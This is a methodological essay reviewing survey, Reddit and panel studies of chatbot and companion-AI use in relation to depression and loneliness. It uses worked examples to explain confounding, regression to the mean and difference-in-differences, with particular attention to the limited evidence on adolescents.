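*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 adults, who were asked in April and May 2025 how often they used AI and given the PHQ-9. One in ten used AI at least daily. Of these daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more, the usual threshold for at least moderate symptoms, compared with 25.9% of everyone else. After adjustment for age, gender, education, income, ethnicity and type of area, daily users had 1.29 times the odds of reaching the threshold (95% CI 1.15 to 1.46).

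Some of the results don't fit a simple account of harm. People who used AI once a day scored 1.08 points higher than people who never used it, but those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the age group closest to adolescents, the association wasn't significant, although with only 214 daily users the estimate must be imprecise. Personal use was associated with more depressive symptoms, but use for work or school was not, which points towards companionship. Perlis and colleagues consider their results equally consistent with AI causing depressive symptoms and with depressive symptoms leading people to use AI more. They add that unmeasured confounders, such as existing psychiatric diagnoses, could also be responsible.

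*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) used three waves of survey data from June 2024 to January 2025. At baseline, 2,862 of 19,099 adults (15.0%) used generative AI several times a week or more. After weighting, these frequent users scored 0.18 points lower on the PHQ-9 at follow-up than the comparison group (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). The researchers found no significant evidence that the effect differed between groups of people.

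The researchers conclude that AI use is unlikely to increase depressive symptoms in most American adults. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* quotes their suggestion that earlier cross-sectional findings "may have arisen from confounding". The researchers accept that their approach cannot rule out large effects in a very small group of people.

Confounding is a reasonable explanation, but the two results are less contradictory than they look. The emulated trial counted people as frequent users if they used AI several times a week, whereas the survey's odds ratio is for daily use. In the survey, 54% of the people who used AI several times a week or more used it daily. If daily use itself raises PHQ-9 scores by the 0.86 and 1.08 points found in the survey, and less frequent use has no effect, the average effect on everyone who uses AI several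 times a week or more would be about 0.5 points. This is just inside the emulated trial's confidence interval.

The results cannot rule out even greater harm from companion use, because the trial counted AI use of any kind as exposure. Most frequent users probably have AI write emails or explain spreadsheets. If 10% of frequent users had a companion and it added 5 points to their depression scores, the average among frequent users would rise by only 0.5 points, which is again within the interval.

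Classifying people by how often they use AI at baseline also doesn't separate new users from those who have used it for a year, so the baseline scores may already include some harm. Only 3,109 people (16.3%) returned for follow-up, which could bias the result if those who dropped out differed from those who stayed. The emulated trial is still better evidence on causation than the survey, because it measures AI use before the outcome.

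### Comparing changes instead of levels

Prior scores also let researchers compare how much each group changed. This is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

Suppose users' average depression score rises from 8 to 10 over a year and non-users' rises from 5 to 6. The gap between the two groups at the end is 4 points. The difference-in-differences is (10 − 8) − (6 − 5) = 1 point.

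This method removes any hidden difference between users and non-users that adds the same amount to scores before and after use begins. If users are shyer than non-users and shyness always adds 3 points to a depression score, the 3 points cancel out, even if nobody has measured shyness.

In return, researchers have to assume parallel trends. Without the chatbot, users' scores would have changed by the same amount on average as non-users' scores did:

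E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | users] = E[Y_after(0) − Y_before(0) | non-users]

This can easily fail for adolescents. A girl may start using a companion in the month her parents separate, and the separation will affect her score afterwards but not before. Or users may already be getting worse. If their average score was 6 a year before they started, 7 six months before and 8 when they started, it might have reached 9 six months later even without the chatbot. If non-users stay at 5 throughout, the method attributes the rise from 8 to 9 to the chatbot.

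Researchers can detect a trend like this if they have several scores from before the start date, which is a good reason to ask about mood monthly, as Aura's TECHWISE study does. Parallel trends before the start date are reassuring, but they don't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without the chatbot, because an event like the separation doesn't show up in earlier scores.

Trends can also be parallel in percentages but not in points. If everyone's score rises by half between the ages of 13 and 15, a group that starts at 8 reaches 12 and a group that starts at 4 reaches 6. The difference-in-differences is 2 points, although both groups have only grown older.

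Matching on the prior score can give a different answer from difference-in-differences with the same data. Suppose users score 3 points higher than non-users both before and after a year of use. The difference-in-differences estimate is zero because the gap has not changed. But if 75% of a gap in scores normally persists over a year, researchers who adjust for the prior score expect a gap of 2.25 points and attribute the other 0.75 points to the chatbot. The right answer depends on why the groups differed at the start. If users have a lasting tendency towards low mood, the gap would have stayed at 3 points anyway and the chatbot had no effect. If their low mood was temporary, the gap should have shrunk, and the chatbot may have prevented that.

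### Regression to the mean

An adolescent's depression score reflects both her usual level and how she has felt that fortnight. When researchers select people with unusually high scores, they select many who are having an unusually bad fortnight, and most of those will score lower next time without any treatment. This is regression to the mean, and matching on an extreme prior score can make it look like an effect of chatbot use.

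Suppose the chatbot has no effect. Future users average 10 on a depression scale and non-users average 5, and neither average changes over the year. Within each group, earlier and later scores correlate at r = 0.7. If the scores are equally spread out on both occasions, a person's expected later score is

group average + r × (earlier score − group average)

Researchers match a user who scores 10 with a non-user who scores 10. The user's score is average for her group, so her expected later score is still 10. The non-user's score is 5 points above his group's average of 5, so his expected later score is 5 + 0.7 × 5 = 8.5. A year later, the matched users are 1.5 points worse off than the matched non-users, and the chatbot appears to have harmed the users.

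The false gap is (1 − r) × (difference between the group averages), whatever score the pair shares. Checking balance won't reveal it, because the matched groups have identical prior scores. Difference-in-differences gives the same false 1.5 points on the matched pairs, but would correctly give zero without matching. Adding matching to difference-in-differences can therefore add bias.

The error can also make a chatbot look helpful. Suppose some adolescents start using a companion in the week after a break-up. They usually score 5 but score 11 that week, and a year later they are back to 5. If non-users score 5 throughout, the unmatched difference-in-differences is −6, even though the users recovered with time and not because of the chatbot.

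*Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI Chatbot-Based Psychosocial Self-Management Program* describes a non-randomised study of women with infertility in which different starting scores may have distorted the comparison. Over two weeks, depression scores improved by 2.16 points in the comparison group and hardly changed in the group that used the chatbot. The comparison group had started with higher scores, and the paper suggests regression to the mean as a partial explanation. A reader who ignored the starting scores might have concluded that the chatbot prevented a recovery.

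Averaging several earlier scores reduces the problem, because good and bad fortnights partly cancel out. If the fluctuations are independent, matching on the average of three scores cuts the false gap in the example from 1.5 points to about 0.6. Researchers can also match on characteristics that explain why the two groups' usual levels differ, such as a history of depression. Under the formula, the false gap disappears if matching makes those levels equal.

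### Replika users on Reddit

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to combine matching with difference-in-differences for a companion chatbot. The researchers searched a Replika forum on Reddit for posts from January 2023 to February 2025 that contained "my Replika" or "my Rep", and found 3,451 people who appeared to be active users. They then collected everything each person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after a start date.

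They did the same for three comparison groups of people who posted in forums: one from forums about general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, one from forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and one from forums about films or cute animals. People in the third group had not posted about AI assistants and had no natural start date, so the researchers assigned each a random date from their posting history, with about the same spread of dates as the Replika users. The first two groups help separate the effect of a companion from whatever draws people to new technology.

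The propensity scores included how often people posted, the 500 words they used most, and how often their earlier posts expressed loneliness, depression, anxiety, stress or suicidal thoughts. Yuan and colleagues divided the range of scores into 100 equal bands and compared people within each band rather than pairing individuals. They excluded people with extreme scores, as well as any band with too few people in either group. This left 1,984 of the original 3,451 Replika users. The 42% excluded were presumably those least like anyone in the comparison groups. The largest standardised mean difference fell from 0.42 to 0.23, which meets the lenient limit of 0.25 but not the stricter one of 0.10.

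Software trained on mental health forums then classified each post. In the table below, the percentage is the matched difference between Replika users and each comparison group, and the number in brackets is the difference-in-differences coefficient. "n.s." means not significant.

| Posts expressing | Compared with chatbot forums | Compared with voice assistant forums | Compared with film and animal forums |
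| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loneliness | +91% (0.58) | +106% (0.58) | +63% (0.44) |
| Suicidal thoughts | +52% (1.39) | +28% (0.95) | +38% (0.61) |
| Depression | +6% (1.28) | −5%, n.s. (1.83) | +15% (1.67) |
| Stress | +2%, n.s. (0.65) | −1%, n.s. (1.35) | +10% (2.12) |
| Anxiety | +2%, n.s. (0.68) | −20% (0.28, n.s.) | +10%, n.s. (0.54) |

The results for loneliness and suicidal thoughts are consistent across all three comparisons and both methods, which makes them hard to dismiss as chance, but the absolute changes are small. If the coefficients are percentage points, as they appear to be, about five more of every thousand posts by Replika users expressed loneliness than would have otherwise. The results for anxiety depend on the comparison group. Some other changes may be good signs, such as a 10% to 13% increase in language about other people.

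The weakest part of the study is its start date, the day someone first posted in a Replika forum, which may be long after they first used the app. Replika launched in 2017, so some people's "before" year could be their third or fourth year of using it. The baseline would then include any early harm. People may also join a forum because something has changed in their lives or in the chatbot.

Posts from the Replika forums could also affect the outcome. The "before" year can't contain any, because the first such post ends it. Yuan and colleagues paraphrase one post from someone who has been losing friends and wonders whether Replika could help with the loneliness. If the "after" year includes posts like this one, the software will count loneliness that came before Replika as a consequence of using it.

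Regression to the mean may also contribute. The results give a mean difference for each group, which seems to be the change from one year to the next. For loneliness, it is 0.03 among Replika users and between −0.30 and −0.47 in the comparison groups. If so, nearly all of the gap comes from the comparison groups becoming less lonely. Perhaps Replika users would have recovered in the same way without the chatbot, but matching may also have selected film fans and Alexa owners who were having an unusually lonely year and then returned to their usual level. The gap in suicidal thoughts is harder to explain this way, because about half of it comes from an increase among Replika users.

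Yuan and colleagues point out that difference-in-differences accounts for hidden confounders that stay constant but not for those that change, such as global news. A bereavement or break-up that leads someone to Replika is a greater worry than news, because it affects only the users, while news reaches every group. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* calls the study one of the first long-term causal examinations of AI companions at this scale, which fairly describes what the researchers attempted.

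What people write in their posts can also change without a change in how they feel. The researchers interviewed 18 adult users of companion chatbots, many of whom valued having somewhere to talk without being judged. Someone who gets used to describing her feelings to a chatbot may also describe them more openly on Reddit.

### A year on Character.AI

The 12-month study by Zhang and colleagues uses questionnaires instead of posts. It covers 1,182 adult Character.AI users in the United States, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. The group's earlier survey of Character.AI users could not show whether low wellbeing came before or after companion use. A second wave of answers should help determine the order.

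The researchers measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to disclose personal matters. For each measure, they estimated a direct path from baseline use to later wellbeing and an indirect path through use at follow-up, adjusting both for baseline wellbeing. They counted the 108 people who had stopped using chatbots as having zero use at follow-up.

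| Measure of use | Direct path from baseline use | Use at follow-up and wellbeing at follow-up | Indirect path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity | −0.03 (p = 0.509) | −0.08 (p = 0.025) | −0.03 (p = 0.025) |
| Companionship, as main purpose | −0.03 (p = 0.274) | −0.06 (p = 0.101) | −0.01 (p = 0.103) |
| Companionship, in people's own descriptions | −0.03 (p = 0.367) | −0.06 (p = 0.040) | −0.02 (p = 0.037) |
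| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (p = 0.369) | −0.07 (p = 0.056) | −0.02 (p = 0.048) |

Baseline use did not directly predict later wellbeing on any measure. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the association is indirect, through sustained use. People who used chatbots intensively at baseline tended to keep doing so, and those who were using them intensively at follow-up had lower wellbeing.

The second half of that path is cross-sectional, because the follow-up questionnaire measured both use and wellbeing. If a man's girlfriend leaves him in the tenth month, he may be miserable by the twelfth and spending an hour a night on Character.AI. His wellbeing is then lower than his baseline predicts and his use is higher, so he strengthens the negative association between use and wellbeing even if the chatbot has done him no harm.

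The direct path is also an imperfect test, because it compares people with the same level of use at follow-up. It therefore leaves out any harm that intensive use at baseline causes by leading to more use later. The direct and indirect paths for intensity add up to about −0.06 standard deviations, which is small but includes the doubtful half of the indirect path.

Zhang and colleagues tried to address the timing by simulating use between the two surveys as a weighted mixture of the baseline and follow-up measures. The association with wellbeing stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to baseline use. One would expect this pattern if recent use matters most, but also if low wellbeing leads to use. Mixing the two existing measures adds no information about whether use or low wellbeing came first.

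The researchers attribute the lower wellbeing to chatbots displacing time with other people. At follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (β = −0.17), and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. But the researchers asked about time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether it fell. The intensive users may have spent less time with other people all along.

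The participants were also established users, half of whom had used Character.AI for more than a year. As in the earlier survey, the baseline sample included no non-users, so the study compares heavier with lighter use. It could miss harm that happens in the first weeks of use and then persists.

### Evidence on adolescents

None of these studies examines adolescents as a separate group. The two studies by Perlis and colleagues and the Character.AI study include only adults. Some of the Reddit users may be teenagers, but Yuan and colleagues do not analyse them separately.

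In a September 2026 review, Nagata and colleagues describe longitudinal evidence on adolescents as "especially limited". They cite one such study on mood and anxiety, of Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worsening mental health. This suggests that distress comes first, though dependence on AI differs from companion use. An adolescent can confide in a chatbot every night without showing signs of dependence, or depend on one for homework.

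*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a newer study, followed slightly older students over three waves. Those who felt more supported by chatbots in the second wave were less lonely in the third, after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores. But perceived support also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which predicted more loneliness. The researchers tried to fit a model that separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, but it did not converge, so lasting differences could account for some of these results.

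*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026) calls for studies that follow young chatbot users over time, with measurements frequent enough to capture short-term changes in both use and risk. For a matched comparison, those measurements would have to begin before the adolescents start using chatbots, which means recruiting them young. Many of the users in a study that recruits at 15 will already have started, but researchers who recruit at 11 may have to wait years for enough participants to start.

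## Loneliness that precedes use

Matching on earlier depression scores does not guarantee that users and non-users were equally lonely. Two fifteen-year-old girls who aren't depressed may have the same score, even though one has just changed schools and eats lunch alone while the other has a close group of friends. If the first girl starts talking to a Replika companion in October and is depressed by summer, pairing her with the second will make the chatbot look responsible for depression that having no friends may have caused.

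Loneliness is the most obvious rival explanation for harm found in a matched study. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Lonely adolescents are more likely than others to take up companion use, and to use chatbots heavily.
2. Lonely adolescents have lower wellbeing later on, with or without a chatbot.
3. Age, sex and family socioeconomic status capture little of the difference in loneliness between users and non-users.
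4. Therefore, a study that matches only on those characteristics overstates the harm from companion use.

### A gradient without any harm

An invented example shows how large the error could be. All 1,000 adolescents in it have the same age, sex and family background, so demographic matching has nothing left to correct. At baseline, 300 are lonely. Of these, 55% don't use companion chatbots, 25% use them lightly and 20% use them heavily. Among the other 700, the figures are 75%, 20% and 5%. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, so a year later 40% of the lonely adolescents and 10% of the others have low wellbeing at every level of use.

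| Companion use | Lonely at baseline | Not lonely | All | Low wellbeing a year later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 165 | 525 | 690 | 118.5 (17.2%) |
| Light | 75 | 140 | 215 | 44 (20.5%) |
| Heavy | 60 | 35 | 95 | 27.5 (28.9%) |

Low wellbeing is more common at each higher level of chatbot use, and heavy users have 1.69 times the risk of non-users. This pattern is due entirely to the share of lonely adolescents in each group, which is 24% among non-users, 35% among light users and 63% among heavy users.

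This gradient appears only because lonelier adolescents use chatbots more. Researchers often treat such a gradient as a sign of cause and effect, on the grounds that a larger dose should do more harm. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.2 to 2.4, so a significance test would count the false result as statistically significant. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not remove the bias.

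The size of the error depends on how much worse lonely adolescents fare. If 25% of them had low wellbeing a year later instead of 40%, the false ratio would be 1.43.

The argument also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. If heavy use raised everyone's risk by a fifth, the study's ratio would be 2.02 instead of 1.69. A critic who attributed the whole increase in risk to loneliness would be mostly right but would miss a real harm.

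### Do lonely adolescents turn to chatbots?

The evidence that they do is fairly consistent, though much of it comes from surveys that measured everything at once.

*Do chatbots fill a social void?* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey by Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt of 1,599 pupils at 15 Danish high schools. Of these pupils, 234 reported a friend-like conversation with a chatbot in the past month, but most of the conversations they described were practical, such as help with schoolwork. Only 39 pupils (2.4%) had social or emotionally supportive conversations. They felt lonelier and less supported by other people than both non-users and pupils who used chatbots for practical purposes.

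The 39 were also more likely to start such conversations when they felt lonely, were in a bad mood or needed to confide in someone. This gives some idea of the order of events, which a single survey usually can't provide, but it relies on pupils' accounts of their own motives. It also doesn't rule out that chatbot use causes loneliness, since a pupil made lonelier by a chatbot may well open it whenever they feel lonely.

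Younger American adolescents with weaker relationships seem to prefer chatbots that talk like friends. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, asked 284 adolescents aged 11 to 15 to read two conversations between a chatbot and a pupil whose group had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot wrote that it cared and would always be there to listen. In the other, it gave similar advice but pointed out that AI has no feelings. Adolescents who preferred the friend-like chatbot had poorer relationships with family and peers, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the other one or liked both. However, preferring a transcript does not show that an adolescent would use a companion every night. Also, 58% of the sample had already used a companion app, so earlier use could have affected both their preferences and their relationships.

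Loneliness is only one reason adolescents use chatbots. Futurism reports that in the Internet Matters survey of 9- to 17-year-olds, 12% of regular chatbot users said one reason was that they had no one else to speak to. Many of the rest presumably wanted help with homework. The argument requires only that loneliness be more common among users than non-users, not that most users be lonely.

### Folk and Dunn's two measures

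Better evidence on the order of events comes from adults. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that participants were 40 years old on average and answered up to four surveys, four months apart. In each survey, they reported how often they had used chatbots socially, such as for regular conversation, companionship or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% reported some social use each time.

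Folk and Dunn measured loneliness with a single question about how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months and with a broader and more stable measure of social connection.

| Measure | Did loneliness predict more chatbot use later? | Did chatbot use predict more loneliness later? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional isolation (one question) | Yes | Yes |
| Social connection (broader measure) | Yes | No significant evidence |

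Both measures support the claim that loneliness leads to chatbot use. They disagree about whether chatbot use leads to loneliness.

Elizabeth Dunn's explanation in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* is that social connection is more like a lasting self-image, which a few months with a chatbot would hardly change, while feelings of isolation shift more easily. This is plausible, but a single question is also a noisy measure, and noise can create a false effect in some analyses.

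Suppose that people's underlying loneliness never changes, that it correlates at 0.3 with chatbot use, and that chatbots have no effect on it. If half the variation in answers to the single question is random noise, adjusting for the earlier answer only partly adjusts for loneliness. Because chatbot use correlates with the loneliness left unadjusted, it appears to predict later loneliness, with a standardised coefficient of 0.11. If only a tenth of the variation is noise, the false coefficient is 0.03. A study could therefore falsely suggest harm when it uses the noisier measure but find none with the better one.

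This problem arises when researchers compare different people. A model that compares each person only with their own usual level would avoid it, though a short spell of loneliness could still raise both chatbot use and later isolation. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by asking several questions about isolation in each survey and averaging the answers. A real effect should then be clearer, while a false one should shrink.

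Folk and Dunn also asked about major life events, such as moving house or breaking up with a partner. People did not use chatbots more after such events, even though break-ups were followed by weaker social connection. This slightly eases the concern that an unrecorded break-up explains both chatbot use and misery, but how adults respond to a break-up may be a poor guide to how teenagers do.

Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory, meaning they had not set out to test these results. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys.

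### Do lonely adolescents do worse later?

Lonely adolescents do have worse mental health later, on average, though it is less clear that loneliness is the reason. *The prospective association of adolescent loneliness and low resilience with anxiety* uses data from HUNT, a large Norwegian health study, to compare adolescents' loneliness with their mental health as young adults. Of those who had been lonely very often, 50% had anxiety as young adults, compared with 20% of those who had not been lonely. For depression, the figures were 21% and 7%. The invented example assumes a fourfold difference in risk, which is larger than either of these differences, although HUNT measured the outcome years later and the example measures it after one year.

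After adjustment for age and gender, adolescents who were lonely very often had 3.71 times the odds of later anxiety. This fell to 2.42 after adjustment for further confounders. For depression, the odds ratio fell from 3.61 to 1.45, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.64 to 3.3, which includes 1, the value for no association. This estimate is imprecise because only 12 of the 57 very lonely adolescents had depression in young adulthood.

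*Loneliness as an active ingredient in preventing or alleviating youth anxiety* cites longitudinal research in which childhood loneliness raised the risk of depression and emotional symptoms up to 24 years later. *Loneliness and Well-Being in Children and Adolescents during the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a Brazilian study in which lonelier children and adolescents had more depression and anxiety at follow-up.

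A matched study of chatbots can be biased even if loneliness is only a marker of other troubles, such as bullying or early depression. Suppose bullying makes a boy lonely, drives him to Character.AI and leaves him depressed a year later, while the loneliness itself does him no lasting damage. If his non-user match was never bullied, researchers would wrongly attribute his depression to the chatbot. Matching on loneliness would remove only part of this bias, so researchers would need to ask about bullying too.

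A stronger objection is that some loneliness passes quickly. A girl who moves to a new town may be lonely for a month, use a companion chatbot in the evenings, and then make friends. She would have recovered anyway, so her loneliness won't make the chatbot look harmful. If researchers match her with a non-user who has been lonely since primary school, the chatbot may even look protective. A loneliness questionnaire should therefore cover how long the feeling has lasted as well as how strong it is.

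### What demographics miss

Matching on age, sex and family background would deal with the problem if those variables captured loneliness well. The closest test in adolescents is *AI Technology panic*, a Chinese study by Huang, Lai and colleagues (2024) that Nagata and colleagues cite in their review. Huang's team surveyed 3,843 adolescents, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022.

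Huang and colleagues adjusted for almost the same characteristics that a basic matched study would use: age, gender and self-rated family socioeconomic status. They also adjusted for how dependent on AI each pupil already was. Even so, pupils who were more depressed in the spring were more dependent on AI in the autumn (β = 0.104), as were those who were more anxious (β = 0.078). Demographic matching would treat two thirteen-year-old girls from similar families as equivalent, even though their later use of AI could differ because one was unhappier to begin with.

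In the other direction, dependence in the spring did not significantly predict depression or anxiety in the autumn (β = 0.018 for both). The 95% confidence interval for depression, calculated from the p-value, runs from about −0.01 to 0.045. The researchers treat effects of 0.03 to 0.07 as small and those up to 0.12 as medium, so the interval rules out a medium effect on depression but not a small one.

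The reasons pupils gave for using AI also fit the argument. Pupils who were more depressed went on to score higher on using AI to escape their problems and avoid being alone, and lower on using it for entertainment or information. These associations were small, at 0.07 or below.

This study is only indirect evidence about companion chatbots. It measured depression and anxiety rather than loneliness, and dependence on AI rather than companion use. It also counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so few of these pupils could have been confiding in anything like a modern companion chatbot.

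*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, a three-wave study of Chinese students, allows a more direct comparison of adjustments. The coefficient linking perceived chatbot support to later loneliness was −0.091 with minimal adjustment and −0.089 after adjustment for demographics. It was −0.165 with full adjustment, which included depressive symptoms and support from family and friends. Leaving out these psychological and social measures therefore made chatbots look less helpful, which is the direction of error expected under the argument. However, the exposure was how supported students felt, not how much they used a chatbot.

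Demographic matching can fail even when loneliness is clearly related to family background. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 adolescents in the invented example come from poorer families, and that 39% of them are lonely, compared with 24% of those from richer families. If chatbot use and later wellbeing still depend only on loneliness, matching on family income reduces the false ratio only from 1.69 to 1.66, because most of the variation in loneliness is within each income group.

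### Matching on an imperfect measure of loneliness

Researchers can address this confounding by measuring loneliness before use begins and matching on it. They need a questionnaire because non-users have not written any messages to the chatbot. If the questionnaire measured loneliness perfectly, matching on it would bring the false ratio in the example down to 1.

Real questionnaires make mistakes in both directions. Sensitivity is the share of lonely adolescents whom a questionnaire correctly identifies as lonely, and specificity is the share of the others whom it correctly identifies as not lonely. If both are 80%, the heavy users and non-users in the example divide up like this:

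| Questionnaire result | Heavy users | Of whom really lonely | Non-users | Of whom really lonely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lonely | 55 | 48 (87%) | 237 | 132 (56%) |
| Not lonely | 40 | 12 (30%) | 453 | 33 (7%) |

Researchers now match each heavy user with a non-user who had the same result on the loneliness questionnaire. The expected share with low wellbeing is 28.9% among heavy users and 20.6% among the matched non-users, a ratio of 1.41. Matching on loneliness has removed less than a third of the gap, even though the balance check would show no difference in questionnaire results between the groups.

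A second questionnaire a few weeks later would help. If its errors are unrelated to those of the first, matching on both results lowers the ratio to 1.26. In practice the errors will be related, because a boy who is too proud to admit he is lonely in September will probably not admit it in October. Asking parents or teachers whether he has friends might add more than asking him again. Matching on the full questionnaire score would also be better than reducing it to "lonely" or "not lonely", because the full score distinguishes someone who sometimes feels left out from someone who always does.

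### Loneliness measured after use begins

The largest study of young people's emotional use of chatbots measured loneliness at the same time as use, so its adjusted result is hard to interpret. Kamilla Bonnesen and colleagues surveyed pupils in grades 4 to 12 at four school boards in Ontario, Canada, between May 2025 and March 2026. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, 8,408 of the 39,761 pupils had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. Of these, 57.7% had serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others.

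Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* reports a ratio of 1.98, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.91 to 2.04. The ratio fell to 1.26 after the researchers adjusted for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork, and "mattering", the sense of being important to other people.

The adjustment removed nearly three-quarters of the excess prevalence. It is tempting to conclude that most of the association was confounding, and that 1.26 is closer to the truth. This would be right if the pupils were lonely before they turned to chatbots. The true figure might then be lower still, since the loneliness measure presumably contains errors and emotional problems are themselves a reason to seek emotional support. (An E-value, the subject of a later section, shows how strong a remaining confounder would have to be to explain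 a ratio of this size.)

But if chatbots made some pupils lonelier, and loneliness then caused emotional problems, adjusting for loneliness removed part of the harm along with the confounding. The survey data cannot show whether loneliness came before chatbot use or resulted from it, and both could be true of different pupils. In the university's account, Bonnesen says the results don't show that AI caused the pupils' struggles, and that using it this way may be a sign that they need more human support.

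Here is how much harm an adjustment for later loneliness can hide. Suppose heavy users and non-users are equally lonely at baseline, with 30% lonely in each group, so there is no confounding. Six months of heavy use raises the share of users who are lonely to 50%. By the end of the year, low wellbeing follows in 40% of those who were lonely at six months and 10% of the rest:

| | Lonely at six months | Low wellbeing at one year |
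| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy users | 50% | 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25% |
| Non-users | 30% | 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10% = 19% |

The chatbot raised the risk of low wellbeing by 6 percentage points. If researchers match users with non-users who were equally lonely at six months, the difference disappears, because they are comparing adolescents harmed by the chatbot with adolescents who were just as lonely for other reasons.

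The estimate could even have the wrong sign. Some non-users who are lonely at six months will be lonely because of bullying, which may also lower their wellbeing in other ways. A girl whose only problem is that she has drifted away from her friends since starting to use Replika may then do better than her bullied match, and the chatbot will appear to have protected her.

It is unclear how often chatbots make people lonelier. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed 3,533 Japanese adults for six months and treated loneliness as a mediator between ChatGPT use and wellbeing. In the cross-sectional data, people who asked ChatGPT questions or sought its advice were lonelier and, as a result, had lower wellbeing. This indirect link was not significant over time. The paper suggests the effects may be short-lived. However, the cross-sectional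 data would look the same if lonely people were already more inclined to ask ChatGPT for advice, and the lack of a significant link over time fits that explanation at least as well.

Randomised trials have found little sign that chatbots increase loneliness over a few weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks and found no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness or three other outcomes. But the trial compared text with voice and personal with impersonal conversations, not chatbot use with no use, so it could not detect an increase in loneliness common to every condition. In another trial, first-year university students talked to a supportive chatbot, talked to another student or kept a journal. Loneliness fell most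 among those who talked to another student, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* notes that this does not show that chatbots are harmful. Neither trial shows how a year of heavy use affects fourteen-year-olds.

Adjusting for other measures can cause the same problem as adjusting for later loneliness. In the 12-month study of adult Character.AI users, the association between intensive use and lower wellbeing at follow-up was not significant after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for time spent with other people in person (β = −0.06, p = 0.074). If in-person contact were a confounder, this result would weaken the evidence of harm. But Zhang and colleagues think intensive use does harm by reducing that contact, in which case the association without this adjustment is the one that matters. Their outcome scale also includes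 the statement "I feel lonely", so adjusting for loneliness at follow-up would remove part of the outcome.

In a study of new users, researchers can match adolescents on loneliness before the first day of use, but not on later loneliness. Continued use is harder to study. If a boy becomes lonelier during his first six months with a companion and then uses it more as a result, his loneliness at six months mediates the effect of his earlier use and confounds the effect of his later use. Matching on it hides harm from the first half of the year, while ignoring it exaggerates harm from the second. Researchers can analyse the two periods separately, each with its own baseline, or weight adolescents at every stage by how likely their actual use was, given their history up to then.

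### When loneliness changes the effect

Even if loneliness is perfectly balanced between users and non-users, the effect of a companion chatbot may still depend on how lonely the adolescent was before using it. A chatbot might help a lonely adolescent and harm one who already has friends, or the reverse. If the size or direction of the effect varies with loneliness, statisticians call loneliness an effect modifier.

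In the first example, 60 of the 95 heavy users are lonely. Suppose heavy use lowers the risk of low wellbeing among the lonely users from 40% to 33%, because the chatbot provides some company, and raises it among the others from 10% to 22%, because they see less of their friends. The average effect on users is then (60 × −7 + 35 × 12) / 95 = 0 percentage points. A perfectly matched study would correctly report no average effect, but a parent reading that result would not learn that heavy use more than doubles the risk for teenagers who aren't lonely.

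The evidence on who benefits is contradictory. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which the positive association between companion use and wellbeing was strongest among the loneliest. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that companion use went with lower loneliness among older people in Guangzhou, especially those with fewer human connections. The vocational college students showed the opposite pattern. Feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness among students with strong support from family and friends (a slope of −0.29), but not among those with weak support (−0.02, not significant).

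These studies differ in age, country and measures, and the first two measured associations at only one point in time, so they don't establish what to expect in adolescents. The Guangzhou result could also reflect selection, if the most withdrawn older people never try a chatbot. Still, the results disagree enough that a study of adolescents should not assume the effect is the same for everyone.

Researchers can check whether the effect differs between lonely and other adolescents by matching exactly on loneliness at baseline and reporting the effect separately for each group. They should define these groups, like the exposure grades, before they see the outcomes. They will also need many more participants, because in the example the harm falls on just 35 of 1,000 adolescents.

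Risk ratios alone can mislead when groups start with different risks. If heavy use adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk, the risk rises from 40% to 45% among lonely adolescents and from 10% to 15% among the rest. The ratios are 1.13 and 1.5, so the chatbot looks far more dangerous for adolescents who aren't lonely, although it harms the same number in every hundred. Reporting the risks alongside any ratio shows readers both the absolute and the relative increase.

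## Other hidden differences and selection into the sample

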